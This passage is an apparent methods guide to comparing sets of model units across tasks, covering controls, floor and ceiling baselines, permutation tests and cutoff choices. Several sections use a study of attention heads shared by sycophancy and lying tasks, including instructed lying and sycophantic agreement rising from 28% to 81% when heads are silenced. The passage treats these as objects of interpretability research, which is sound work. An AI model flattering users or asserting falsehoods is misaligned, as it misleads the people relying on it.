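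A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on real tags and 92.8% on random ones. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the hidden-layer probe and 26.0 for the linear one. Subtracting the control accuracy can also reverse a ranking. The first layer of the model they studied gave slightly higher accuracy than the second, but lower selectivity.

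However, accuracy on random labels depends on the model's representations as well as the probe's ability to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy fell substantially. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same random tag. A control for overlap has the same weakness if it differs from the real task in more than the ability under study.

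### What each control isolates

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated real task | The pipeline and general language processing | The content and ability of the original task |
| The same prompts with random answer labels | Prompts, format and possible answers | The link between prompt and answer |
| Neutral text split at random into two "tasks" | Ordinary text | Any systematic difference between the tasks |
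| The same words in shuffled order | Vocabulary and length | Word order and most of the grammar |
| The same format without the ability | Layout, instructions and form of the answer | The ability in question |

An unrelated real task is the most general control, but a single one may happen to share something with the original tasks, so it is better to use several and compare each with both original tasks. The control should also match incidental properties of the comparison, such as language. If the question is whether a paragraph and its French translation activate the same features, the floor should come from an English paragraph and an unrelated French one, since two English paragraphs would share features that respond to English.

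In a random-label control for attribution scores, the researcher flips a coin for each prompt to decide which of two answers counts as correct. This reverses the sign of every unit's score on about half of the prompts. A unit that scored +0.6 on each of 100 prompts had a total of 60 with the real labels. With random labels, its total averages zero, with a standard deviation of 6. For a unit that scored +0.1 on each prompt, the standard deviation is 1. The first unit is therefore still likely to have the larger absolute total, although neither total now reflects the task. The overlap between two lists of units selected by such totals shows how much overlap can come from the units' scale alone.

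This control fails if the pipeline takes absolute values before adding up the examples, because the coin flips then leave the original list unchanged.

A control task can randomise the labels in several ways. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from a model's internal states, and success rates differed between positions in the text. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels within each position, which preserved that position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they had learned more than which positions tend to succeed.

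Two random halves of neutral text still share a task, because both require the model to predict ordinary text. Their overlap shows how many places on a list go to units that ordinary text would select. If the pipeline ranks units by the difference between two conditions, the researcher can instead split the text into four random parts and contrast the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Neither contrast contains a real difference, so overlap above the uniform baseline comes from units whose activations vary widely.

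The control with the same format as the original task is the hardest to design and often the most informative. For multiple-choice science questions, the control could be to pick the longest of the four options. The model still has to read the options and answer with a letter, but it doesn't need to know any science.

### Units that respond to particular words

Shuffling the words in each sentence tests how far a list of selected units depends on vocabulary. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) selects neurons and SAE features that are active mainly in one language or a few. It does this once on normal sentences and once on the same sentences with the words in random order, then compares the two lists.

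The lists largely coincided, with a Jaccard index often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Two lists of equal length with an index of 0.7 share about 82% of their units. Neurons were stable across languages, but SAE features were less stable for several languages written in the Latin alphabet. Changing the script had a much larger effect. When Verma and colleagues transliterated sentences from other scripts into Latin letters, the index between the old and new lists was typically below 0.3.

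A list of "Hindi neurons" therefore consists mostly of neurons that respond to Hindi words in Hindi script, and much less to Hindi grammar. These neurons still matter for predicting Hindi. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing those on both the normal and the shuffled list multiplied the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on Hindi by 2.79, while removing random neurons multiplied it by 1.06. But a similar overlap between two Hindi grammar tasks would be weak evidence of shared grammar.

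Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found a similar problem with features that seem to represent reasoning. They ranked SAE features by how much more active each was on reasoning text than on general web text, and kept the top 100. Reasoning text contains many characteristic words, such as "wait" and "let", so a feature that responds to one of them can rank high.

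To test this, they inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into web text. Across combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features became more active. This range includes weak effects, which are easier to reach by chance because Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 combinations in their main results, 23 to 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect, with an average of 44.

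They then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. For each feature, a language model searched for text without reasoning that activated it and for paraphrases of reasoning that failed to activate it. None passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The test is strict, because the search could run for up to ten rounds and a feature had to withstand both kinds of counterexample. It also doesn't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features. But two reasoning tasks could easily share dozens of features because both contain "wait" and "let". A suitable floor would come from inserting those words into web text and contrasting it with ordinary web text in the same way.

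### How an overlap shrinks against stricter controls

Pandey's study of the attention heads that respond most strongly to false statements shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In the sycophancy task, a user proposed a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asked for confirmation. In the factual lying task, the model judged whether a statement was true or false. The two tasks used different questions.

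The sycophancy and lying tasks share 13 of their top 15 heads in Gemma 2 2B, and the heads' layers don't explain the overlap. Pandey then replaced the lying task with controls. A question-answering task that required a judgement of correctness also shared 13 heads with sycophancy, but a version without that judgement shared only five. For unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic, the overlap was 4 to 7 times the level expected by chance, which corresponds to between four and eight heads if these figures come from the same model.

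| Baseline for Gemma 2 2B | Shared heads | Observed 13 as a multiple | Excess, in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random lists | 1.1 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| Sentiment and topic tasks | about 4 to 8 | 1.6 to 3.3 | 5 to 9 |
| Question answering without judging correctness | 5 | 2.6 | 8 |

An overlap of 12 times chance is therefore only two or three times the overlap that other tasks produce. The excess of about eight heads is still more than half of the list, so the main finding for this model still holds.

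The evidence is weaker for a third task, instructed lying, in which the prompt tells the model to assert something false. In Gemma 2 2B, its list shares six heads with sycophancy, while the list for the control task, which involves no judgement of correctness, shares five. Six shared heads have a p-value of about 0.0002 against random lists, but this is weak evidence because the control's five also have a low p-value, about 0.002.

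Pandey describes tasks that involve correctness as overlapping at 12 to 25 times chance, well above the unrelated controls, but the paper's tables show a wider range. Sycophancy and factual lying overlap at 10.2 to 56.3 times chance in the eight models tested with the layer-based null. Sycophancy and instructed lying overlap at 5.5 to 25.7 times chance in seven models. The two lowest of these values, 5.5 and 7.0, are within the range of the unrelated controls.

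Each model needs its own controls, because the ratio depends on the number of heads. The controls' range of 4 to 7 times chance therefore can't serve as a floor for larger models. A control that shares a third of its list gives 4.6 times chance in Gemma 2 2B. In a Llama model with 5,120 heads and lists of 72, the same third would give about 24 times chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, instructed lying shares 26 of 72 heads, or 25.7 times chance, which may be no more than unrelated tasks would share.

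Agreement with opinions is another useful control, because claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza" have no correct answer. Of the heads shared by sycophancy and factual lying, four of 13 in Gemma 2 2B and 23 of 25 in Qwen3 8B were also on the list for opinions. The overlap in Qwen3 8B is therefore hardly specific to correctness. Pandey replies that the heads' output for opinions points in a nearly perpendicular direction, so the same heads may carry different information in the two cases, which a count of shared heads can't show.

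The excess over the floor is smaller when counting SAE features instead of heads. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy and factual lying share 41 of their top 100 features. Classifying film reviews as positive or negative shares 24 with sycophancy and 32 with lying. Pandey mainly compares the 41 with the 24, but 32 is an equally valid floor, and with it the excess is only nine features. Pandey therefore describes the shared features as responding to evaluation in general, with an emphasis on factual correctness.

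The overlap also depends on how heads are ranked. When Pandey ranked them by exact patching effects, the tasks shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 11 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but only three in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper lists those three as 2.8 times chance, apparently because it uses Gemma's baseline. Llama has 1,024 heads, so the expected overlap is 15²/1024 = 0.22, and three shared heads are 13.7 times chance. Three heads are still only a fifth of the list, compared with two thirds under the original ranking.

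Finally, a head can appear on both lists without being necessary for both tasks. Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (69% to 70%).

### How much a task overlaps with itself

To measure a ceiling, the researcher randomly divides a task's examples into two halves, uses each half separately to select units, and calculates the overlap between the two sets of units. Averaging the results over many random divisions makes the estimate of the ceiling more stable.

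In an earlier example, two tasks used the same 1,000 units, but their noisy lists shared only about 250. Two lists for the same task would also share about 250, so the overlap between the tasks is as high as it could be.

The two tasks usually have different ceilings, and the geometric mean of the two is a sensible ceiling for the pair. Suppose each of task A's lists contains a proportion r_A of its true units and each of task B's lists a proportion r_B, with those units chosen at random, and the pool is so large that lists rarely share wrong units. Task A's overlap with itself is then r_A², and task B's is r_B². If both tasks use the same true units, their overlap with each other is r_A × r_B, which is the geometric mean of the two self-overlaps.

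An observed overlap can then be placed between the floor and the ceiling:

scaled overlap = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose each list for an arithmetic task and a logic task contains 1,000 neurons. Two separately measured lists for arithmetic share 640 neurons, and two for logic share 423, so the ceiling is √(640 × 423) ≈ 520. Control tasks share 120 on average, which is the floor. If arithmetic and logic share 300, their scaled overlap is (300 − 120)/(520 − 120) = 0.45.

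This means the overlap lies 45% of the way from the floor to the ceiling, not that the tasks share 45% of their neurons. The result also depends on the measure, since converting all three counts to Jaccard indices before scaling gives 0.39 instead of 0.45. If the floor and ceiling are close together, small errors in either can change the scaled value greatly, so a report should also give all three original numbers.

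All the lists must come from the same number of examples. If the researcher selects units from 1,000 examples to compare the tasks but from 500 to measure the ceiling, noise lowers the ceiling more than it lowers the observed overlap. The scaled value is then too high and may exceed 1. The simplest solution is to compare half of task A's examples with half of task B's.

Pandey's results allow a rough calculation for Gemma 2 2B. When Pandey replaced the trivia questions with questions from another dataset, all of the top 15 heads stayed the same for sycophancy and 14 did for factual lying, so the ceiling is about 14.5. The floor is the five heads shared with the control task that doesn't require judging correctness. The observed overlap of 13 heads therefore scores (13 − 5)/(14.5 − 5) = 0.84. Instructed lying has six shared heads and would score only about 0.1 if its ceiling is similar.

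### Input variation within one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how misleading an overlap can be without a ceiling. In the main task, a model sees a sequence of words, then the first few of them again, and must copy the word that came next in the original sequence. The researchers kept this rule fixed but used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common. For each band, they drew three fresh datasets and selected the important connections between model components on each. The overlap between selections from the same band gives a ceiling, and comparing it with the overlap between bands shows the effect of word frequency.

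The table below adds the Jaccard index expected for random sets, calculated from the average share of connections selected. This value is the floor for the scaled overlap.

| Model size, in parameters | Same band | Different bands | Random sets | Scaled overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
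| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Judging by the index alone, the largest model (0.366) seems to handle rare and common words quite differently, while the smallest (0.763) seems to handle them alike. But their scaled values are almost the same, because most of the difference between the models comes from how much the selection varies within a single band. A control task would probably give a higher floor than random sets do, which would lower the scaled values somewhat.

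Word frequency has a small effect on the selection, since the gap between the second and third columns is statistically significant in every model. But it seems to have little to do with how the models copy words, because connections found in only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own. To check that the method could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the method found separate mechanisms.

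This ceiling applies to one kind of prompt. In the earlier comparison of task variants, changing a task's syntax or subject could lower the average Jaccard index to between 0.30 and 0.66. Random halves of one template's examples are therefore enough for a claim about that template, but a claim about addition in general needs a ceiling measured across different ways of posing addition problems.

### Shared examples and shared reference prompts

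The two halves must not share examples, because the random quirks of an example affect every list made from it. If the halves were identical, their lists would be too, and the ceiling would be 100% however noisy the scores. Partial overlap inflates the ceiling less, but it still makes real sharing between tasks look weaker than it is. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, so all paraphrases of a question belong in the same half.

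Examples shared between two different tasks raise the observed overlap. If the examples for both tasks mention the same people or places, units that respond to those names can appear in both lists. Pandey avoided this by using separate sets of trivia questions for sycophancy and lying. But the two versions in Verma and colleagues' shuffling test have to contain the same words, so their overlap partly reflects the particular sentences in the sample.

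Shared reference texts are easier to overlook. Suppose units are ranked by their average activation on a task minus their average on a set of reference texts, and two tasks use the same set. If a unit's activation happens to be unusually low on those texts, its score is too high for both tasks. When all three averages are equally noisy, half of the noise variance in each score comes from the reference texts, so the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5.

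This can create considerable overlap even when no unit responds to either task. In that case, if the noise is normally distributed and each list holds the top 1% of units, the two lists share about 13% of their entries instead of the expected 1%. Permuting unit labels within layers would not remove this overlap, because the noise belongs to individual units. Drawing a separate set of reference texts for each task does remove it. Anyone comparing the feature lists from Ma and colleagues' two reasoning datasets would need the same precaution, because the study contrasted both datasets with the same web text. Control tasks need it too, since a control that shares its reference texts with only one of the two original tasks will have an inflated overlap with that task.

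## Choosing what to shuffle in a permutation test

A permutation test randomly shuffles some labels in the data, recomputes the overlap, and repeats this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with an overlap at least as high as the observed one. Each kind of shuffle breaks some relationships in the data and preserves others, and a small p-value is evidence only about the relationships that the shuffle breaks.

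Geneticists face the same choice. A typical experiment compares the activity of thousands of genes in patients and healthy people, lists the genes that differ, and counts how many of them belong to a set with a known function. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) compares two ways of testing this count. One shuffles the genes, which tests whether genes in the set differ more often than other genes. The other shuffles the labels "patient" and "healthy" and rebuilds the list after each shuffle, which tests whether any gene differs. For overlap between tasks, units correspond to genes and prompts correspond to people.

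Every permutation test assumes exchangeability. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) define this in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* as the condition that rearranging the data does not change their joint probability distribution. The condition has to hold only under the null hypothesis, and only for the rearrangements that the test uses.

### Calculating the p-value

If b of B random shuffles reach the observed overlap, the p-value is

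p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the observed arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. Otherwise, the p-value would be zero whenever no shuffle reached the observed overlap. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene differed between the groups, about 30 would get a p-value of zero and stay significant after any correction for multiple tests.

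*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if all shuffles differ from each other and from the original arrangement. If shuffles can repeat, the formula gives a p-value that is slightly too high, which is a safe error. For example, with two groups of five people and 100 random shuffles, none of which reaches the observed value, the formula gives 0.0099 and the exact p-value is 0.0080.

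With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + B), or about 0.0001 for 10,000 shuffles. Pandey shuffled attention heads within layers 10,000 times and got this minimum p-value in all eight models. The limit also matters when correcting for multiple tests. In the study of 43 languages, the strictest Holm–Bonferroni threshold for grammatical number was 0.000075, which no result from 10,000 shuffles could meet. Meeting it would take at least 13,319 shuffles.

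### Shuffling the identities of the units

The null hypothesis here is that every unit is equally likely to be on task B's list, whether or not it is on task A's.

```
observed = number of units on both lists
repeat B times:
    replace task B's list with k random units from the pool
    record the number of units on both lists
b = number of shuffles with at least the observed overlap
```

Shuffling the order of the features in one of two lists reproduces the hypergeometric test, so the simulation is useful only for variants without a simple formula. It takes seconds because the researcher selects the real lists only once. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which studies the Turing test through linguistic features, used this kind of shuffle to test overlap. To test how well the features predicted a label, it shuffled the labels and refitted the model.

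The shuffled units must be exchangeable, which they aren't if some are more likely to be selected than others or if units tend to be selected together. Suppose a pool of 10,000 neurons consists of 1,000 groups of ten, and the neurons in a group are always selected together. Two random lists of 100 neurons still share one neuron on average, but they share ten or more about 10% of the time. Under the hypergeometric test, that probability would be about one in 20 million.

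Goeman and Bühlmann found the same problem with shuffling genes, which wrongly treats them as independent and can make p-values far too small. They also point out that such a test corresponds to repeating the experiment with new genes and the same people. For a language model, that would mean testing new neurons on the same prompts, but a real replication would keep the neurons and change the prompts. Phipson and Smyth likewise recommend shuffling samples instead of genes where possible.

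This test can give a small p-value when the shared units are ones that almost every task selects, so a small p-value alone doesn't show that two tasks share a mechanism specific to them.

### Flipping the direction of prompt pairs

The next test repeats the random-label control from the previous section many times. Its null hypothesis is that neither task's prompt pairs consistently shift any unit's score in one direction.

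```
store every unit's score on every prompt pair
repeat B times:
    for each task:
        for each prompt pair:
            flip a coin
            if tails, reverse the sign of all scores for this pair
        add up the scores and select the top k units
    record the overlap between the two new lists
b = number of shuffles with at least the observed overlap
```

The shuffle removes the task signal without changing any unit's activations, so each unit keeps the same scale and firing rate. Using one coin flip for all units in a pair also preserves the correlations between units.

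The researcher must reverse either the difference in activation or the choice of correct answer, but not both. In the agreement example, swapping the prompts "The keys" and "The key" reverses the difference in activation. If the answers "are" and "is" are also swapped, the gradient reverses too, so the two sign changes cancel and the score hardly changes. A test that swaps both prompts and answers would therefore produce nearly the original lists every time.

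Once the scores are stored, the test needs no further runs of the model, because each shuffle requires only adding and sorting. The scores for 1,000 prompt pairs and the 239,616 neurons of Gemma 2 2B take up about one gigabyte per task.

Winkler and colleagues explain that sign flips require independent errors with symmetric distributions. A unit that scores +9 on one pair in ten and −1 on the others averages zero, but its scores aren't symmetric. Paraphrases of the same pair aren't independent, so their signs should be flipped together.

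In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used a related control. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Two lists for the same phenomenon, made from separate halves of the data, shared between 63% and 95% of their units. They then repeated the selection using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled ungrammatical. These lists shared 1.03% of their units, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Units with a large scale therefore caused no measurable overlap in this pipeline, probably because it ranks units by t-value, which adjusts for scale. A ranking by summed attribution scores does not.

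A small p-value from sign flips shows that scale alone doesn't explain the overlap, but the overlap may not be specific to the two tasks, since units that handle a shared answer format can have a consistent effect on both. A large p-value can occur even when the tasks do share units. For example, if the shuffled lists fill up with the same high-variance units, they might share 60 of 100. Two real lists that share 40 units with consistent effects would then fall below the null average.

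### Pooling the examples of both tasks

A researcher can test whether two tasks differ at all by shuffling examples between them. The null hypothesis is that both sets of examples come from the same distribution.

```
put the stored scores of both tasks' examples into one pool
repeat B times:
    deal the examples at random into two groups of the original sizes
    select the top k units for each group
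    record the overlap between the two lists
b = number of shuffles with an overlap as low as observed, or lower
```

This test uses the lower tail because a difference between the tasks should make their overlap lower than that of two mixed groups. Suppose the mixed groups share 640 of 1,000 units on average and never fewer than 600, while the real tasks share 300. With 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.0001, so the tasks differ. But 300 shared units may be far more than unrelated tasks would share.

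This shuffle takes about as much computation as sign flips, but exchangeability is harder to achieve because any difference in vocabulary, length or difficulty can violate it. If task A's scores are ten times larger than task B's, A's examples dominate both mixed groups, so the two lists are nearly alike and the null overlap is too high. Rescaling each task's scores to the same average size reduces this problem.

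A small p-value does not show that two tasks use separate mechanisms. In the earlier study of copying rare and common words, the difference was significant but the mechanism was apparently the same. A large p-value does not show that the mechanism is shared either, because with few examples, noise can make every overlap low, however the researcher assigns the examples to the two tasks.

### Shuffling which tasks belong to which group

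With several tasks, a researcher can test whether related tasks overlap more than unrelated ones, as Han and colleagues did with 46 tasks. The null hypothesis is that overlap does not depend on how the tasks are grouped.

```
compute the overlap of every pair of tasks
observed = mean overlap within groups − mean overlap between groups
repeat B times:
    shuffle the group labels among the tasks
    recompute the difference from the same overlaps
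b = number of shuffles with at least the observed difference
```

The lists and overlaps stay fixed, so the test takes very little time. It requires the tasks to be exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis any task could equally well have been in any group.

This invented example is small enough to work out by hand. It has three arithmetic tasks and three grammar tasks, and the table shows how many units out of 100 each pair of tasks shares.

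| | Subtraction | Multiplication | Agreement | Tense | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 30 | 24 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Subtraction | | 27 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Multiplication | | | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Agreement | | | | 22 | 18 |
| Tense | | | | | 20 |

The six pairs within a group share 141 units in total, or 23.5 on average. The nine pairs between groups share 72, or 8 on average. The observed difference is therefore 15.5.

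There are 20 ways to choose three of the six tasks for the first group, but only ten distinct groupings, because it doesn't matter which group is called first. One is the original, and each of the other nine swaps one arithmetic task with one grammar task. When multiplication is swapped with agreement, the pairs within groups share 30, 8, 10, 9, 11 and 20 units, an average of 14.7. Pairs in different groups average 13.9, so the difference is 0.8. The remaining eight groupings all give negative differences.

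None of the nine alternatives comes close to 15.5, so the p-value is (1 + 0)/(1 + 9) = 0.1. This is the smallest p-value possible with six tasks in two groups of three, and it is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even though every pair within a group shares more units than any pair across groups.

### Why tasks and not pairs

Shuffling the labels "within" and "between" among the 15 pairs would give a much smaller p-value. There are 5,005 ways to choose which six pairs count as within a group, and only the original reaches the observed difference, so p = 1/5,005, or 0.0002.

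That p-value is wrong because the pairs aren't independent. Five of them include the addition task's list, so if that list contains many widely used units, all five overlaps rise together. Shuffling pairs also creates impossible groupings, such as one that puts addition with subtraction and subtraction with multiplication but separates addition from multiplication.

The imbalance grows with the number of tasks. Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied 67 phenomena, which form 2,211 pairs, and each phenomenon appears in 66 of those pairs. They used a t-test to compare overlaps within and across 12 grammatical categories and reported p = 0.0312. This value is consistent with a one-sided test on the 12 category averages, which avoids treating the 2,211 pairs as independent. The averages still aren't fully independent, because the same pair can count towards the cross-category averages of two categories.

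Shuffling tasks instead of pairs is a form of the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. The test measures how closely two tables of pairwise values match, then shuffles the items in one table. It moves each item's whole row and column together because the values depend on each other, as *Identification of genes associated with complex traits* explains. For a grouping of tasks, the second table contains a 1 for each pair in the same group and a 0 for every other pair. *Multivariate analyses in microbial ecology* calls this version a goodness-of-fit Mantel test.

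The number of distinct groupings limits the p-value:

| Tasks | Groups | Distinct groupings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 of 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 3 of 2 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 2 of 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 9 | 3 of 3 | 280 | 0.0036 |
| 10 | 2 of 5 | 126 | 0.0079 |

More shuffles can't lower these limits. With six tasks in two groups of three, 10,000 random shuffles would reproduce the original grouping about 1,000 times, again giving a p-value of about 0.1. With so few groupings, listing them all is simpler.

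### Families of similar tasks

The group test can give a small p-value even if the model doesn't organise its abilities along the lines of the groups. If each group contains several versions of the same task, those near-duplicates alone raise the overlap within groups. Random shuffles usually separate them, so the original grouping has more within-group overlap than most shuffled ones.

Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, measured how serious a similar problem is in ecology. They simulated two unrelated quantities at 50 places on a map, each varying smoothly so that nearby places had similar values. A Mantel test should have found a false relationship 5% of the time, but with the smoothest data it did so 25% to 40% of the time, and up to 55% with 200 places. The test shuffles the places, which destroys the smoothness of one quantity as well as any link between the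 two.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared 57 languages and found that those with more similar syntax share more units for subject-verb agreement. Related languages also tend to resemble each other in vocabulary and script, so a Mantel test on these data could give a small p-value even if syntax had no influence of its own.

One remedy is to shuffle related items as a block. *Multi-level block permutation* distinguishes shuffling whole blocks from shuffling within them. *Drivers of gut microbiome variation within and between groups*, a study of wild primates in Madagascar, kept all samples from the same animal together when testing whether members of a group had similar gut bacteria.

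Shuffling whole families instead of single tasks allows far fewer distinct shuffles. Twelve separate tasks can be split into two groups of six in 462 ways. If they form six families of two, with three families in each group, there are only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.1.

### Significant overlap that isn't specific

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects. The sentences either put the verb directly after the subject or separate the two with a phrase or clause, as in "The woman behind the cars observes". For each structure and language, the researchers used activation patching between singular and plural subjects to select the 30 neurons that most affected the choice of verb form.

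Mueller and colleagues found that the overlap between languages was significantly above chance for every structure in XGLM, a multilingual model with 25,600 neurons by their count. Two random lists of 30 neurons from this pool share at least one neuron only 3.5% of the time, so a single shared neuron would be significant at the 5% level. In multilingual BERT, with 9,984 neurons, the probability is 8.6%, so significance would require two shared neurons. They found significant overlap for only a few combinations of structures in that model, and the higher threshold may explain part of the difference.

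The same structure in two languages generally shared no more neurons than two different structures did, so the overlap was not evidence of neurons specific to one structure. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons may serve syntax in general. In English, the agreement lists had almost no neurons in common with lists for frequent word pairs or plausible meanings.

A researcher can test directly for structure-specific sharing by shuffling which structure in one language pairs with which in the other. Counting singular and plural intervening nouns separately gives five structures and 120 possible pairings, so the p-value could be as low as 0.008.

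*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* ran this kind of test on neurons that respond to the same label in sound and in text. For five emotions in the model Qwen2.5-Omni, the average Jaccard index was 0.174 when the labels matched and 0.113 when they didn't, compared with about 0.0001 for random lists. Every matched pair had a p-value of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁵⁵ against random lists. Shuffling the labels instead gave a p-value of 0.042, because five of the 120 pairings, including the real one, had a difference at least as large as the one observed. This is some evidence of sharing specific to each emotion, but mismatched emotions already have about two thirds of the matched overlap. For speaker gender, matched labels had about twice the overlap of mismatched ones, but two labels allow only two pairings, so the p-value can't be lower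 than 0.5.

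## Choosing the cutoff and reporting overlap across cutoffs

The tests described so far treat the list lengths as fixed, but a researcher can get very different overlap scores from the same two rankings by changing the cutoff.

### One shared core, four cutoffs

Suppose a pool has 10,000 units. The same 50 units fill the first 50 places in both tasks' rankings, and the other 9,950 follow in unrelated orders. For any k of at least 50, the two top-k sets share on average

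X = 50 + (k − 50)² / 9,950,

which is the shared core plus the chance overlap among the other units.

| k | Shared units | Jaccard index | Jaccard index expected by chance | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 0.336 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 140.7 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 2,512.6 | 0.336 | 0.333 | 0.005 |

The Jaccard index is the same at k = 100 and k = 5,000. At k = 100, almost all of the shared units belong to the core. At k = 5,000, two random lists would share 2,500 units on average, and the observed overlap is only 12.6 units higher. That is half a standard deviation, so a test at this cutoff would probably miss the core. The index reaches its minimum, 0.071, at about k = 707.

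Short lists can hide the core too. If the core's 50 units are ranked in a different order for each task, two lists of 25 share 12.5 units on average, and the index is again about a third. The ideal cutoff here is 50, but a researcher doesn't know the size of the core in advance, and real scores usually decline without a clear break.

### Five rules for setting the cutoff

A researcher can select a fixed number of units, a fixed percentage, all units above a score threshold, the smallest set that supplies a given share of the total attribution, or the smallest set whose removal or retention has a given effect on performance. These rules can give different results when one task concentrates its attribution in a few units and the other spreads it over many.

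For example, let two tasks each have a total attribution of 1,000 across the same pool of 10,000 units. For task A, 100 units score 8 each. For task B, 1,000 units score 0.8 each, including all 100 of task A's high-scoring units. The remaining units in each task have tiny scores, and their rankings are unrelated between the two tasks.

| Rule | Length of A's list | Length of B's list | Shared | Expected by chance | Jaccard index |
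|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 (1%) | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 5.3% |
| Top 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 182 | 100 | 10% |
| Score above 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Score above 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 80% of attribution | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Within one pool of units, selecting a fixed number is equivalent to selecting a fixed percentage. Across models with pools of different sizes, a fixed percentage keeps the proportion of overlap expected by chance constant, while a fixed number does not. Both rules select the same number of units for each task, even if one task has more important units than the other. For example, if task A has 100 important units and task B has many more, a cutoff of k = 100 omits most of task B's important units, while k = 1,000 adds 900 unimportant units to task A's list.

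A score threshold depends on the scale of the scores. Task B's list becomes empty when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1, even though the model is unchanged. *RACE* shows a similar sensitivity in real data. Its score is a cautious estimate of how consistently a neuron contributes to its layer's output. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% reduced the share of neurons with a positive score from 81.75% to 62.24%, while the highest-ranked neurons stayed largely the same. For two random lists that each contain these shares of the neurons, the expected Jaccard index would fall from 0.69 to 0.45.

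The share-of-attribution rule doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and it selects more items when a task's attribution is spread more widely. The scores must all have the same sign, because positive and negative scores could cancel in the total. Like a score threshold, the rule produces lists of unequal length, which limits the Jaccard index. In the example, the index can't exceed 10%, even though every item on task A's list is also on task B's.

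Changing the percentage doesn't necessarily remove such a limit. In Li and Subramani's neuron sets for Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG, the hard science questions had 37 neurons and the colour questions had 763 when K, the percentage of neurons selected for each example, was 1%. At K = 20%, they had 621 and 17,700. The highest possible Jaccard index between the two tasks stayed below 5% throughout.

A performance rule sets the cutoff by how the selected units affect the model's accuracy. The researcher can add units in order of their scores until the model reaches, say, 90% of its normal accuracy with all other units ablated, or remove units until accuracy falls by half. These two versions can give very different lists. If a model has two mechanisms that can each do the task alone, keeping one preserves accuracy, but the researcher must remove both to lower it. The list also depends on the accuracy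 target and on the activation value used to replace ablated units.

For most comparisons, the best main rule is to select a fixed percentage of units, chosen in advance, because this gives lists of equal length and a simple baseline. Reporting how many units supply half of each task's attribution is also useful because it shows whether the same percentage means something different for the two tasks.

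### A baseline at every cutoff

An overlap curve shows the score at several cutoffs. The cutoffs should usually be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each point needs its own baseline, calculated from the lengths of the lists at that cutoff. The floor, the ceiling and any matched null also change with the cutoff, so they need their own curves.

The three-way comparison of mathematics, programming and Wikipedia text in *RACE* illustrates the value of several cutoffs:

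| Share of units selected | Attention units | MLP neurons | Ratio | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.264 | 0.085 | 3.1 | 0.00003 |
| 5% | 0.249 | 0.110 | 2.3 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.258 | 0.137 | 1.9 | 0.004 |

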